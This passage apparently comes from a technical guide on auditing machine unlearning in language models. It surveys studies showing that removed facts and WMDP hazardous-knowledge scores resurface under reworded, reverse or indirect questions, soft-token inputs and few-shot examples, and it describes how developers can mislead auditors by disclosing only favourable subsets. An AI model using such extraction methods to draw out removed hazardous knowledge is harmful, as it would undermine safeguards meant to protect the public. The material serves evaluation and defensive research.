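Yang and Yeung, whose rank test compares forgotten facts with invented ones, also measured how wrong developers can be if they check only the trained wordings. They used nine small language models with five random seeds each. In each of the 45 combinations, they taught the model four invented facts to forget and four to keep, each in three wordings. They built a reference model by repeating the training without the facts to forget. They then ran several unlearning methods at different settings to produce their 820 unlearned models.

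A common way to judge such a model is to compare its predictions with the reference's on the trained wordings. Yang and Yeung took the models that met this criterion and tested them on paraphrases not used in training. On average, the loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than on facts the model had never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16).

A nat is the unit of loss when the loss is the negative natural logarithm of a probability. If $p$ is the probability that the unlearned model gives to an answer and $p_0$ is the never-learned level, then

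$$(-\ln p) - (-\ln p_0) = -2.82, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{p_0} = e^{2.82} \approx 17$$

The minus sign is a bad result for the developer, because a lower loss means that the model gives the answer a higher probability. These models gave the supposedly forgotten answers about 17 times the probability they should have. (If the loss is an average over tokens, the factor applies to each token.) The gap is about three times the 0.93 nats of variation between retrained models, so chance doesn't explain it.

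Gradient ascent, NPO and a method called KL reversion all train on a loss computed from particular wordings, and between 77 and 87 percent of the models they produced failed the test on new wordings. Forgetting carried over to new wordings better with methods that edit the weights more directly, such as subtracting a task vector, but these methods did more damage to the facts the model should have kept.

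KL reversion trains a model to answer forget questions as it did before it learned the facts. On the wordings used in training, KL reversion and the task vector method came about twice as close to the reference as gradient ascent and NPO did. But no model produced by KL reversion met Yang and Yeung's final standard, because questions worded differently still drew out the facts.

A developer who chooses among many unlearned models by their scores on trained wordings can pick a bad one without meaning to deceive anyone. In the 15 combinations where at least one model met the final standard, the model that looked best on trained wordings was on average 5.17 nats from the reference on new wordings. Yang and Yeung's picks were 0.80 nats away. The comparison favors their picks, because they used this distance to choose them, but a distance of 5.17 nats is a problem by itself.

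To check that new wordings could distinguish good unlearning from bad, the researchers kept another set of wordings sealed until the end and published a hash of it. In all 45 combinations, the test with these wordings rejected the model that still knew the facts, and in 44 it accepted the retrained reference. The study's main limits are that each model had only four facts to forget and at most 1.7 billion parameters.

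### Other kinds of question

Peleg and colleagues varied the kind of question as well as the wording. Direct questions about the Challenger disaster name the event and ask for a detail. Reverse questions give the detail and ask for the event. Indirect questions leave out the name and identify the event another way, such as by its date. The researchers wrote 15 versions of each question, used different language models to write the training and test versions, and counted a fact as known if any version revealed it.

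The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still revealed, so 4 percent is one fact. In every column except the last, the developer's forget set contained only direct questions. For the last column, Peleg and colleagues trained on their SUITE dataset, which adds reverse questions and a much broader retain set. Neither training set includes indirect questions.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any kind | Any kind, trained on SUITE |
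|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 92 | 36 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

On direct questions, RMU seems to have removed all but one of the 25 facts. With indirect questions added, the model revealed 20 of them, and on reverse questions it revealed all 25. The direct questions were already new paraphrases, so an auditor who only reworded the developer's questions would have passed this model.

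Peleg and colleagues found that RMU's disruption set in at every capitalized "Challenger" but not at the lowercase word. Direct questions contain the name, while indirect and reverse questions don't, which may explain why their results differ. In this case, RMU seems to have removed the model's ability to respond sensibly to a name.

The reverse figures may overstate what a model knows, because it could do well on many reverse questions with very little knowledge of the details. For example, anyone who knows that Challenger broke apart can say which shuttle "broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff" without knowing the number. The indirect questions don't have this weakness because they don't contain the answer.

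JensUn and JensUn++, which train the model to refuse instead of only making the right answer unlikely, held up best. JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own method, and they tuned all the methods on this topic, so its lead may be smaller on other topics. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, also removed most of the facts. But with the narrow training data, it cut the model's accuracy on all the retain questions from 51 to 24 percent. SUITE raised that to 45 percent.

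### What a narrow retain set hides

A developer can also misjudge over-forgetting if it tests with the retain questions it trained on. In the same experiment, the narrow retain set covered subjects related to the Challenger disaster but had no questions about the shuttle itself. The table gives the percentage of retain questions the models answered correctly.

| Method | Questions used in training | New questions, same subjects | New questions about the shuttle |
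|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| GradDiff | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0.0 |
| JensUn | 26.9 | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| JensUn++ | 24.1 | 32.0 | 0.0 |

The NPO model's score on its own retain set rose from 27.7 to 76.5 percent, but its score on new questions about the same subjects fell from 36.0 to 20.8 percent. NPO, GradDiff and PDU train on the correct answers to the retain questions, so the models learned those answers while losing related knowledge. RMU and the two JensUn methods train the model to behave as it did before unlearning, and they did little harm on those subjects. No method protected the shuttle's earlier history well, and four of the six erased it. A test of unrelated general knowledge would not have revealed this damage either, since NPO's score on one fell only from 86 to 85.

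In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) found similar damage from unlearning hazardous biology. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless questions on subjects close to the WMDP biology questions, four for each of 25 categories. They also tried several ways of prompting each model to reveal the removed knowledge, and recorded its highest score on the WMDP questions.

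| Model and method | WMDP biology, asked directly (%) | WMDP biology, best attack (%) | All MMLU subjects (%) | Harmless questions nearby (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B, simNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |

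After RMU, Zephyr's MMLU score fell by about one point, while its score on nearby harmless questions fell by half. No biologist checked these questions, though an expert checked a matching set on computer security. The original models got nearly all of them right, so they are probably easier than the WMDP questions.

The direct scores also did not show a large difference between methods. RMU and simNPO, a simplified version of NPO, both lowered Llama 3's score nearly to chance. Under attack, the simNPO model recovered to 60 percent while the RMU model barely recovered, the opposite of what one would expect from the Challenger results.

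The two findings may be compatible. WMDP questions are full of technical terms, and the attacks mostly add text before the questions and leave those terms in place. If RMU disrupts the model whenever certain words appear, it should resist such attacks but fail to stop the model from answering questions that avoid those words. RMU also damaged Llama 3 so badly that little biology knowledge may have been left to recover. The Zephyr result is better evidence in RMU's favor, because that model kept most of its general ability.

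### Pictures and text about the same thing

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, studied models that accept images as well as text. Their benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. For each target, they trained with five images and tested with ten others. They asked about it in two ways, by showing a picture without the name and by giving the name without a picture. The forget set included both kinds of question.

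Before unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered 74.86 percent of the multiple-choice image questions about the forget targets and 79.89 percent of the text questions. After unlearning with RMU, it correctly answered 4.54 percent of the image questions and 74.11 percent of the text questions. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the image score fell from 88.82 to 2.48, while the text score fell only from 86.32 to 83.91. The models could no longer use a picture of a landmark to answer questions about it, but they could still answer nearly as many text questions about it as before.

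The image score of 4.54 is also suspiciously low, since guessing among four options would give about 25 percent. A model that scores far below that is probably not giving valid answers. As with "Challenger", RMU seems to have disrupted the model's response to a certain kind of input. The name can't be the trigger this time, because the model still answers the text questions, which contain it.

RMU's effect carried over to pictures not used in training, so only the text questions revealed the problem. GradDiff brought both scores on LLaVA close to zero, but the model's accuracy on images of things it should have remembered fell from 72 to 48 percent. Chew and colleagues conclude that none of the nine methods they tried solves the task.

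### A warning from 2024 and what came of it

Researchers knew about this danger before these studies. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 papers on unlearning and found that 82 percent measured success with fixed forget and retain questions. They argued that such benchmarks encourage developers to tailor their methods to the test.

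They showed that even a keyword search can "solve" TOFU. Their filter leaves the model and its knowledge unchanged, but replaces the model's reply with a refusal whenever the question or the reply contains the full name of an author from the forget set. On the largest forget set, it refused 99.7 percent of the forget questions and let every retain question through. The only failure was an item that gave just an author's last name.

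They also found that a published method, which uses a classifier to recognize questions about forbidden subjects, relied on an accident of the test software. The software put a heading with the subject before each question, and the classifier had learned to rely on the word "college", which tended to appear in the headings of harmless questions. Without the headings, the classifier was right only 37 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss.

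In another experiment, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each harmless exam question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP forget set. The original model generally did slightly better with this change, because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, overall accuracy dropped by 28 percent. This fits the idea that RMU reacts to particular words, and it means a retain score can depend on whether those words appear.

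They recommended that benchmarks include held-out questions, and several later ones do. *GONE* (2026) trains only on direct questions and keeps paraphrased, reversed and multi-step ones for the test. It also drops every question that the original model couldn't answer, so that a failure after unlearning isn't just a gap the model already had. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores each forget question by its worst paraphrase, so a single wording that brings out the answer counts as a failure. For retain questions it uses the average, because a paraphrase can lead to a correct answer that doesn't match the reference.

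Scoring by the worst paraphrase makes a test stricter, but it also adds up false alarms. If a model that never learned a fact has a 2 percent chance of seeming to know it on any one wording, and the wordings are independent, the chance of at least one false hit in 15 wordings is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{15} \approx 0.26$$

An auditor who uses this rule should therefore run the same questions on a model that never learned the facts, if one exists. False hits can't have been common in the Challenger test, because JensUn++ revealed no facts there after training on SUITE.

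The practice that Thaker and colleagues criticized persists. Chew and colleagues reviewed eight earlier benchmarks for models that accept images. Five used the same data for unlearning and testing, and the other three separated only part of it.

### When the forget set may be enough

Chew and colleagues make one exception, for targets that are exact strings, such as a card number or a password. They think testing on the forget set may be adequate for these. There is only one correct answer, so the auditor can compare it with the model's output character by character, without needing another model to judge the meaning. The model also can't infer the string from other facts it has learned, as it might infer the year of a shuttle disaster.

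Even when the developer's forget set includes the exact fact to be removed, such as a card number, it may not include all the ways people can ask for it. A model may withhold the number when asked the trained question but reveal it when asked another way. Trying some new wordings takes little effort, so the auditor should do it even in this case.

However its questions are worded, a forget set tests only what the model outputs, so it can miss information that remains in the weights. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught a model invented private details about 400 people, including postcodes, and then applied existing unlearning methods. After one of these, the model usually replied with nonsense that contained no postcode, but with full access to the model's internals they could still recover up to 97 percent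 of the forgotten postcodes. Testing with the forget set may therefore be enough to show that a model won't output a postcode, but not that the postcode is gone from a model whose weights are public.

### When the test supplies the answer

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model still has knowledge it has lost. Someone who has the forget set knows the right answers, and can use a program to adjust the input until the model produces one of them. The program uses that answer to guide its adjustments, so the answer may have come from the input, and producing it doesn't prove that the model still had the knowledge.

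The clearest case is the soft token, an artificial input that corresponds to no word and consists of numbers the auditor can adjust freely. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used soft tokens to draw out facts about TOFU's invented authors. This took about as much effort with unlearned models as with models that still had the facts, or with the original models, which had never been trained on them. Soft tokens could even make a model output long strings of random characters, which it can't have memorized from its training data.

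When a test's adjusted input supplies the knowledge being tested, a hit is weak evidence that the model retained it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, counts such hits as false positives. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that some tests re-teach the model while testing it, so published evaluations can understate the success of unlearning as well as overstate it. They propose that tests put as little new information into the model as possible.

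Auditors should keep the answers away from the person or program that writes the inputs. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) requires an extraction test to use the secret only to score the output, since otherwise the auditor can't compare the result with guessing. Ordinary prompts can break this rule too. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated method of writing attack prompts because its prompts often contained clues or parts of the answers.

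Comparing the model with one that never had the knowledge also helps. If both models give the same answer to the same input, the answer probably came from the input. The indirect Challenger questions pass a simple version of this check, because they give the date of the accident and ask for the number of seconds, which nobody could work out from the date.

### Showing only what went well

A developer can mislead an auditor by disclosing only the part of its forget set on which unlearning worked well. Peleg and colleagues used JensUn++ to remove four topics from the same small Llama model, one after another. At the end, the model's answers revealed none of the facts about the first three topics (the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials and Steve Jobs's illness), but they still revealed 12 percent of the facts about the fourth, Britney Spears's conservatorship. A developer that showed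 an auditor only the first three topics could truthfully report a perfect result on everything it had disclosed.

With only four topics, the auditor should insist on testing them all. That isn't possible with a large forget set, and the auditor then has to make the selection. Suppose a set covers 1,000 facts and the model still knows 100 of them. The developer can pick 900 facts to show without a single failure. If the auditor picks 30 facts at random, the chance that the model has forgotten all 30 is only

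$$\binom{900}{30}\bigg/\binom{1000}{30} \approx 0.04$$

As with a sample of texts, the developer has to finalize the list before anyone draws from it, and the sample can't reveal facts missing from the forget set.

Developers can also demonstrate their method on invented facts, which may make it look better than it is, as Deeb and Roger's results suggest. Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones they had taught the models through fine-tuning. With NPO, the invented knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the training data, while the real knowledge faded much more slowly.

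They offer a mathematical reason. For fine-tuned facts, the developer can simply go back to the copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and this costs none of the knowledge which that copy had. For knowledge from the main phase of training, there is no such copy. Let $\gamma$ be how far the score on the target has to fall, and suppose that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ can lower it by at most $Kd$. The parameters then have to move by at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that such a move can improve the score on the knowledge to keep by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$, and that it carries a penalty of at least $\mu d^2/2$. The loss of wanted knowledge is then at least

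$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

which is positive if $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough. The penalty term assumes that the target and the wanted knowledge are entangled, and Chew and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption. The formula makes the intuition precise more than it proves it.

The developer also chooses the training settings, which can change which method looks better. When Chew and colleagues compared RMU with a rival method, KL Min, RMU clearly won at one learning rate, but KL Min won by a wide margin at a rate five times as high. A developer that says its method beats the alternatives should therefore explain how it chose the settings for each.

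An auditor who picks facts at random can still be misled if the developer chooses the type of question. A random sample of GEMMU's image questions, however large, would have shown almost no failures after RMU.

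## Building test questions without the developer's sets

An auditor who has only the written target must decide what to ask without knowing which facts the developer had in mind. Suppose the developer promises that its model has lost the Challenger disaster as a whole topic, instead of 25 listed facts. A reasonable order of work is:

1. Divide the topic into subtopics, using only the wording of the target. For Challenger these might be the flight, the cold weather that morning, the failed seal, the crew, the inquiry, and the break in shuttle flights that followed.
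2. Choose facts in every subtopic, with about as many from the small ones as from the large. An auditor who picks facts in proportion to how often people write about them will mostly ask about the crew and the breakup, which the developer is also most likely to have covered.
3. Turn each fact into direct, reverse and indirect questions, some with answer options and some without.
4. Remove or rewrite questions that a model could answer without knowing the fact.
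5. Put the questions to the original model and set aside those it can't answer.
6. Add control questions, which resemble the target questions but ask for knowledge the model should keep. If a target question asks how long Challenger's last flight lasted, a control could ask how long the first shuttle flight lasted.
7. Keep the questions private, so that no developer can train on them. The auditor can publish a hash of the file before testing, to show later that nobody changed it.

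### Facts from experts or from a language model

For WMDP, Li and colleagues had experts start from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and write questions for those steps. In computer security, the steps run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in. The experts concentrated on finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, which is often the hardest part. An auditor can copy this approach for any field, and its advantage is that a critic can read the list of steps and point out a missing one.

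Writing new test questions is expensive. The WMDP benchmark cost more than $200,000, or at least $54 for each of its 3,668 questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked every question. An audit can use fewer questions. At the same rate, 300 would cost about $16,000, although recruiting experts and planning the topics takes about as much effort for a small set as for a large one.

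A language model is far cheaper. Zhu and colleagues designed their synthetic textbook method to write forget sets, but an auditor could adapt it. It needs only the name of a field, and GPT-4o-mini does the writing:

- The model lists 10 subtopics.
- For each subtopic it writes 20 short points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. That makes $10 \times 20 \times 4 = 800$ points.
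- It writes five textbook chapters on each point, or 4,000 chapters.
- A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

As forget sets for RMU, these texts matched the expert-chosen papers on Mistral but did much worse on Llama 3. These results don't measure how good the method would be at writing probes. A forget set can work without covering every fact because the damage from RMU spreads, but a probe tests only the fact it is about. Another unlearning method, ELM, worked better on Llama 3 with the generated text than with the papers, so RMU's poor result there may have more to do with how the model and the unlearning method interact than with anything missing from the generated chapters.

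The benefit of working in steps probably carries over to writing test questions. When Zhu and colleagues dropped the subtopics, audiences and points and asked directly for chapters on biosecurity, the texts repeated each other more, and their repetition score rose from 0.76 to 0.93, where 1 is the worst. They also tried giving GPT-4o-mini a keyword and asking for key facts. Applying RMU with those facts left Llama 3's score almost unchanged, at 71.2 percent compared with 71.0 before. Test questions written without the steps would probably keep covering the same few well-known facts.

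The auditor can stop at the 800 points and write test questions about each, because the chapters and long sentences are needed only for training. The auditor can also use the four audiences to sort the questions. Points for schoolchildren are mostly knowledge the model should keep, so they can become control questions, while PhD-level points may cover the knowledge it should have lost. Someone who knows the field should check at least a sample of both, because nobody has tested the method for this purpose.

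### Asking the audited model what it knows

CONFS, the procedure that Kim and colleagues built for making forget sets, gets its facts from the model itself. It gives the model a person's name and prompts it five times to recall everything it can. GPT-4o breaks the replies into single facts, such as a person, the attribute "profession of father" and its value. If a value has details of its own, such as a book's publication year, the procedure prompts the model for those too. GPT-4o then writes one or two questions per fact. The audited model answers each question five times, and a classifier estimates how likely each answer is to contradict the original one. If the average is 0.7 or higher, the procedure discards the question.

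Kim and colleagues tried this on 20 invented authors from TOFU. Their model had been trained on 400 questions about these authors and had learned the answers, giving the correct ones a probability of about 0.99. The procedure produced 757 questions, and the consistency check cut them to 300. These 300 questions recovered 38 percent of the 400 known facts, and 43 percent of the questions matched a known fact.

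The 38 percent figure is conservative because a question counted only if it covered a whole reference answer, and many of those answers combine several facts. In more than half of the misses, the set contained at least part of the answer. Even so, free recall missed many facts that the model would have given if asked directly.

The bigger problem for an auditor is that this approach finds only facts the model will still output. A model that refuses to discuss Challenger will list no facts about it, even if it retains them. An auditor with a copy of the original model should therefore use that copy to generate the questions, then test the unlearned model on them. Without the original, free recall is useful only when it produces a fact. If the prompt is just the word "Challenger" and the model's output includes that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, the model has retained that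 fact, because the prompt didn't supply it.

The auditor also has to check the answers against a reference work, because a question with a made-up answer can't test whether the model has lost a real fact. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, count a stable mistake as knowledge because the model will repeat it to users. The method covers only facts about named people and things, so it wouldn't suit laboratory procedures or other skills.

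### Questions a model can guess

Here is a poor multiple-choice question. Why did some engineers advise against launching Challenger?

- A. Fog
- B. High winds
- C. Cold could stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters and let hot gas escape
- D. A radio fault

Someone who has never heard of the accident would probably pick C, because it is the longest and most specific answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP biology, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

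To find the guessable questions, they gave three language models the options without the questions. The models scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 percent. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right, which is 32 percent. If their correct guesses had been unrelated, the expected share would have been

$$0.547 \times 0.514 \times 0.501 \approx 0.14$$

so the models were probably picking up the same clues. They might instead have seen the benchmark in training, but the highest score came from Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before the benchmark's release.

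O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and named the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of their own models.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Filtered by key terms alone | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Filtered, with a classifier in the final phase | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

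The filtered models did much better on the guessable questions than on the rest, so the full benchmark overstates what they know. But the unfiltered model beat them by 17 to 24 points on the guessable questions, compared with about 9 points on the others. If only the length of the options mattered, all three models should have scored about the same on the guessable questions. Ruling out a wrong option probably takes some knowledge of biology, so deleting these questions also removes some evidence of knowledge.

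The remaining questions aren't free of clues either, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models guessed wrong. I would be cautious about treating a score slightly above 25 percent on them as evidence of remaining knowledge.

An auditor writing new questions can avoid most guessable ones by making the answer options equally long and detailed, then checking whether a few models can pick the right option without seeing the question, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Rewriting a guessable question instead of deleting it keeps its fact in the test.

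### Questions the model could never answer

Small models fail many expert questions even before unlearning, so dropping those questions can remove much of a test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, had GPT-4o write short questions about the fictional authors in TOFU and dropped those that the model got wrong before unlearning. This left 16 questions for testing whether the model had forgotten two authors and 80 for testing whether it had forgotten ten.

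Chen and colleagues also tested a model that another team had trained to forget Harry Potter and released without its forget set. GPT-4o again wrote the questions, which they put to both the original and the unlearned model. They dropped the questions that both models got wrong and those that both got right, which left 35. This suited their aim of seeing whether special prompts could bring back lost answers. In an audit, dropping the questions that both models got right would be a serious error, because it removes evidence that the unlearned model still has the knowledge.

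The original model may also have guessed. Suppose it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. If the auditor keeps a question only when the model gets it right $n$ times, with the options reshuffled each time, the share of kept questions that the model really knew is about

$$\frac{k}{k + (1-k)/4^n}$$

For $k = 0.4$, this is 73 percent with one attempt and 98 percent with three. The formula assumes that the guesses are independent, which is another reason to remove the guessable questions first.

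A filtered model has no earlier version that knew the answers. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model of the same design for comparison, but few developers will train a large model twice. The auditor may have to use another developer's model of similar size, which is a rougher guide to what the model would have learned without filtering.

### Control questions close to the target

Control questions show whether the unlearning was selective. The harmless biology questions that Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write are one example, and their matching set for computer security also has 100 questions. Raw scores on target and control questions are hard to compare, because the original models got nearly all the controls right but only 42 to 69 percent of the WMDP questions. It helps to subtract the score from guessing, $g$, and calculate how much of the rest the model kept:

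$$\text{share kept} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - g}{s_{\text{before}} - g}$$

Here $s_{\text{before}}$ and $s_{\text{after}}$ are the scores before and after unlearning, and $g$ is 25 percent. Applied to Diamant and colleagues' scores, the formula gives these percentages:

| Model, method and subject | WMDP questions | Harmless questions nearby | All MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU, biology | 16 | 30 | 97 |
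| Zephyr-7B, RMU, computer security | 32 | 30 | 97 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM, computer security | 26 | 18 | 82 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO, computer security | 58 | 72 | 68 |

In computer security, Zephyr kept about the same share of the harmless knowledge as of the targeted knowledge after RMU. The general exam, MMLU, does not show this. With 100 control questions, the shares in the middle column have a margin of error of up to about 14 points. The differences between the first two columns are therefore uncertain, but the contrast with MMLU is much too large to be chance.

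The biology row is less trustworthy than the others because only language models judged its control questions, and one of the three judges had also written them.

With only four control questions per category, a single answer moves a category's score by 25 percentage points, so an auditor can measure average damage but can't tell which categories were damaged. An auditor would also do better to choose controls that the original model answers correctly about as often as the target questions, since unlearning may affect easy and hard knowledge differently.

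### Searching for lost harmless knowledge

A fixed set of controls can reveal damage only in the areas its author chose to test. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to look for further damage. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and that can't be answered from the forget set.

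The search works by trial and error. The question writer, a copy of Llama-2-7B, produces a question $q$, the unlearned model gives a response $r$, and a third model scores the pair:

$$J(q,r) = \mathbb{1}_{q\ \text{valid}}\Big[10\cdot\mathbb{1}_{r\ \text{gibberish}} + \big(1-\mathbb{1}_{r\ \text{gibberish}}\big)\,c(q,r)\Big]$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, and $c(q,r)$ runs from 0 to 9, with higher values for worse responses. A nonsense question therefore scores 0, and a sensible question that gets gibberish scores 10. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce high-scoring questions. Extra reward terms encourage variety, since the writer could otherwise find one weakness and keep asking about it.

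For a Zephyr model unlearned with RMU, the search produced 1,627 questions with the top score. Ko and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to remove invalid questions and any answerable from the forget set, then removed near-duplicates, which left 75. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 7.7, while the unlearned model averaged 1.04 and got the lowest score on 98.7 percent of its answers. Unlearning had lowered its MMLU score only from 58.5 to 57.4 percent.

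The search kept questions because the model failed them, so the 98.7 percent figure doesn't estimate how often the model fails on harmless questions in general. A better guide is a set of 105 questions that Ko and colleagues wrote from keywords in the forget texts, without a search. The model got the lowest score on 46 percent of those, which is still a lot of damage. For example, it couldn't coherently explain how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

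This method uses the forget set for keywords and for filtering. An auditor without the forget set could take keywords from the written target and filter with the written boundary. More of the results could then be disputed, because a vague boundary doesn't settle whether a question about virology counts as harmless.

Telling the developer about each failure may not solve the problem. Using an unlearning method called LLMU, Ko and colleagues added failed questions to the retain set, repeated the unlearning, and searched again. The share of newly found questions with the lowest score was 89 percent at the start and 87, 95 and 92 percent after the first, second and third rounds. They also tried training the unlearned model directly on the failed questions. The version that best prevented new failures lowered the share to 15 percent, but it gave harmful responses to 90 percent of the harmful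 prompts. An auditor who reports failures should therefore run a fresh search on the repaired model and repeat the target questions.

### Putting other text before the question

A model may fail a question asked alone but answer it correctly after related text. Diamant and colleagues tested this by putting solved example questions before each WMDP biology question. The examples came from high school and college biology exams, from their own harmless questions, or from WMDP itself. The table gives the percentage of questions Zephyr-7B answered correctly.

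| Version | No examples | School and college biology | Harmless questions nearby | Other WMDP questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| After ELM | 26.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 39.7 |
| After RMU | 31.7 | 28.6 | 24.4 | 24.9 |

After ELM, the model seemed to have almost no knowledge left, but adding ordinary exam questions as examples alongside each test question brought back most of its score. The examples probably didn't supply the answers, because they didn't help the original model at all. An auditor who asked each question alone would have missed the knowledge that was still there. The effect was much weaker on Llama 3, where ELM's score rose from 33 to 39 percent at most, and the other methods showed no such recovery.

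Examples can also make a damaged model worse. When harmless examples preceded the harmless questions, the RMU model's score fell from 47 to 25 percent, while the ELM model's rose from 28 to 93. Several other unlearned models also scored exactly 25 percent in this test, as they would if they gave the same letter every time. If so, the score shows that the model has stopped working on such inputs and is weak evidence of what it knows, so the auditor should read the answers as well as score them.

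A related check puts the answer in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. Each question should be answerable by an expert without the abstract, but hard for a non-expert without it and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a model processes forget texts, often failed even with it. An auditor can use this check to tell a model that lacks a fact from one that can't handle the subject at all. O'Brien and colleagues used papers from the WMDP forget set, but an auditor can choose other published papers on the same subject.

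### Keeping the questions private

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can tune its unlearning until the score looks right. But Li and colleagues argue against private tests of hazardous knowledge. They say these tests tend to cover a few specific risks, so a low score is weak evidence about the rest, and that secrecy makes it harder for other researchers to measure and reduce the danger.

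Both concerns are reasonable. An auditor can partly address Li and colleagues' objection by publishing the procedure, the number of questions per subtopic, the scores and a few sample questions, while keeping the other questions for later audits. An outside expert could also inspect the full set under a confidentiality agreement.

Test questions are hard to keep private. If the developer hosts the model, every question passes through its computers, so the auditor should assume that the developer could have kept a copy, and write new questions before testing a later version. Using a language model to write the questions carries the same risk, especially if the developer under audit runs it.

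An auditor can avoid that risk by running an open model on their own machines, which seems to reduce quality only modestly. Kim and colleagues scored questions on how many known facts they covered and how many of the questions matched a known fact. When they replaced GPT-4o with open models of seven and eight billion parameters, the combined score fell from 0.40 to 0.38 with one model and 0.37 with the other. Zhu and colleagues found that Mistral could write forget sets that worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, although Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity set.

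### Missing topics and hazardous questions

Experts writing test questions overlook subtopics, and a language model tends to leave out whatever was rare in its training data. A model with safety training may also refuse to write questions about the most hazardous part of a field, where the auditor most needs them. If the developer used the same language model to write its forget set, the test and the forget set may have the same gaps. In that case, the auditor will miss knowledge that the unlearned model still has.

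Using two sources that work separately helps, and it gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose an expert lists $n_1 = 40$ subtopics, a language model lists $n_2 = 50$, and $m = 30$ are on both lists. The expert found 30 of the model's 50, or 60 percent. If that is the expert's usual rate, the total number of subtopics is about

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 50}{30} \approx 67$$

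The two lists together contain 60 subtopics, so about seven are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that the lists are independent. If both sources overlook the same obscure subtopics, the true number is higher, so the auditor should treat the estimate as a minimum.

Questions about a dangerous field can themselves be hazardous, particularly with an answer key. An auditor can take the same precautions as Li and colleagues did with WMDP, store the answers separately, and let only named people see them. Even the list of subtopics may be sensitive, since Li and colleagues state that they couldn't publicly list every relevant area of biology. In such a field, the auditor may have to publish only an overall score and give the breakdown by subtopic to just the developer and the regulator.

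## Combining the two and locating the gaps

An auditor who has both their own probes and the developer's forget sets can sort them all by subtopic to see whether a model still knows something because the unlearning failed or because the developer had no texts about it. An auditor will write different probes if they read the forget set first.

### An order of work

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the written target. Without it, nobody can say whether a failed question counts.
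2. The auditor lists subtopics, writes the probes, and publishes a hash of both files. On the same day, the developer publishes hashes of the model, the forget set and the retain set. After that, neither can adjust their material to suit the other's.
3. The developer hands over its sets, or a partial version such as topic counts.
4. The auditor sorts the texts and the probes into one list of subtopics, adding any that appear only in the forget set. This comes before the testing because someone who knows which probes failed may be tempted to move awkward ones out of scope.
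5. The auditor tests the original model and the unlearned model with the probes and with questions made from the developer's texts.
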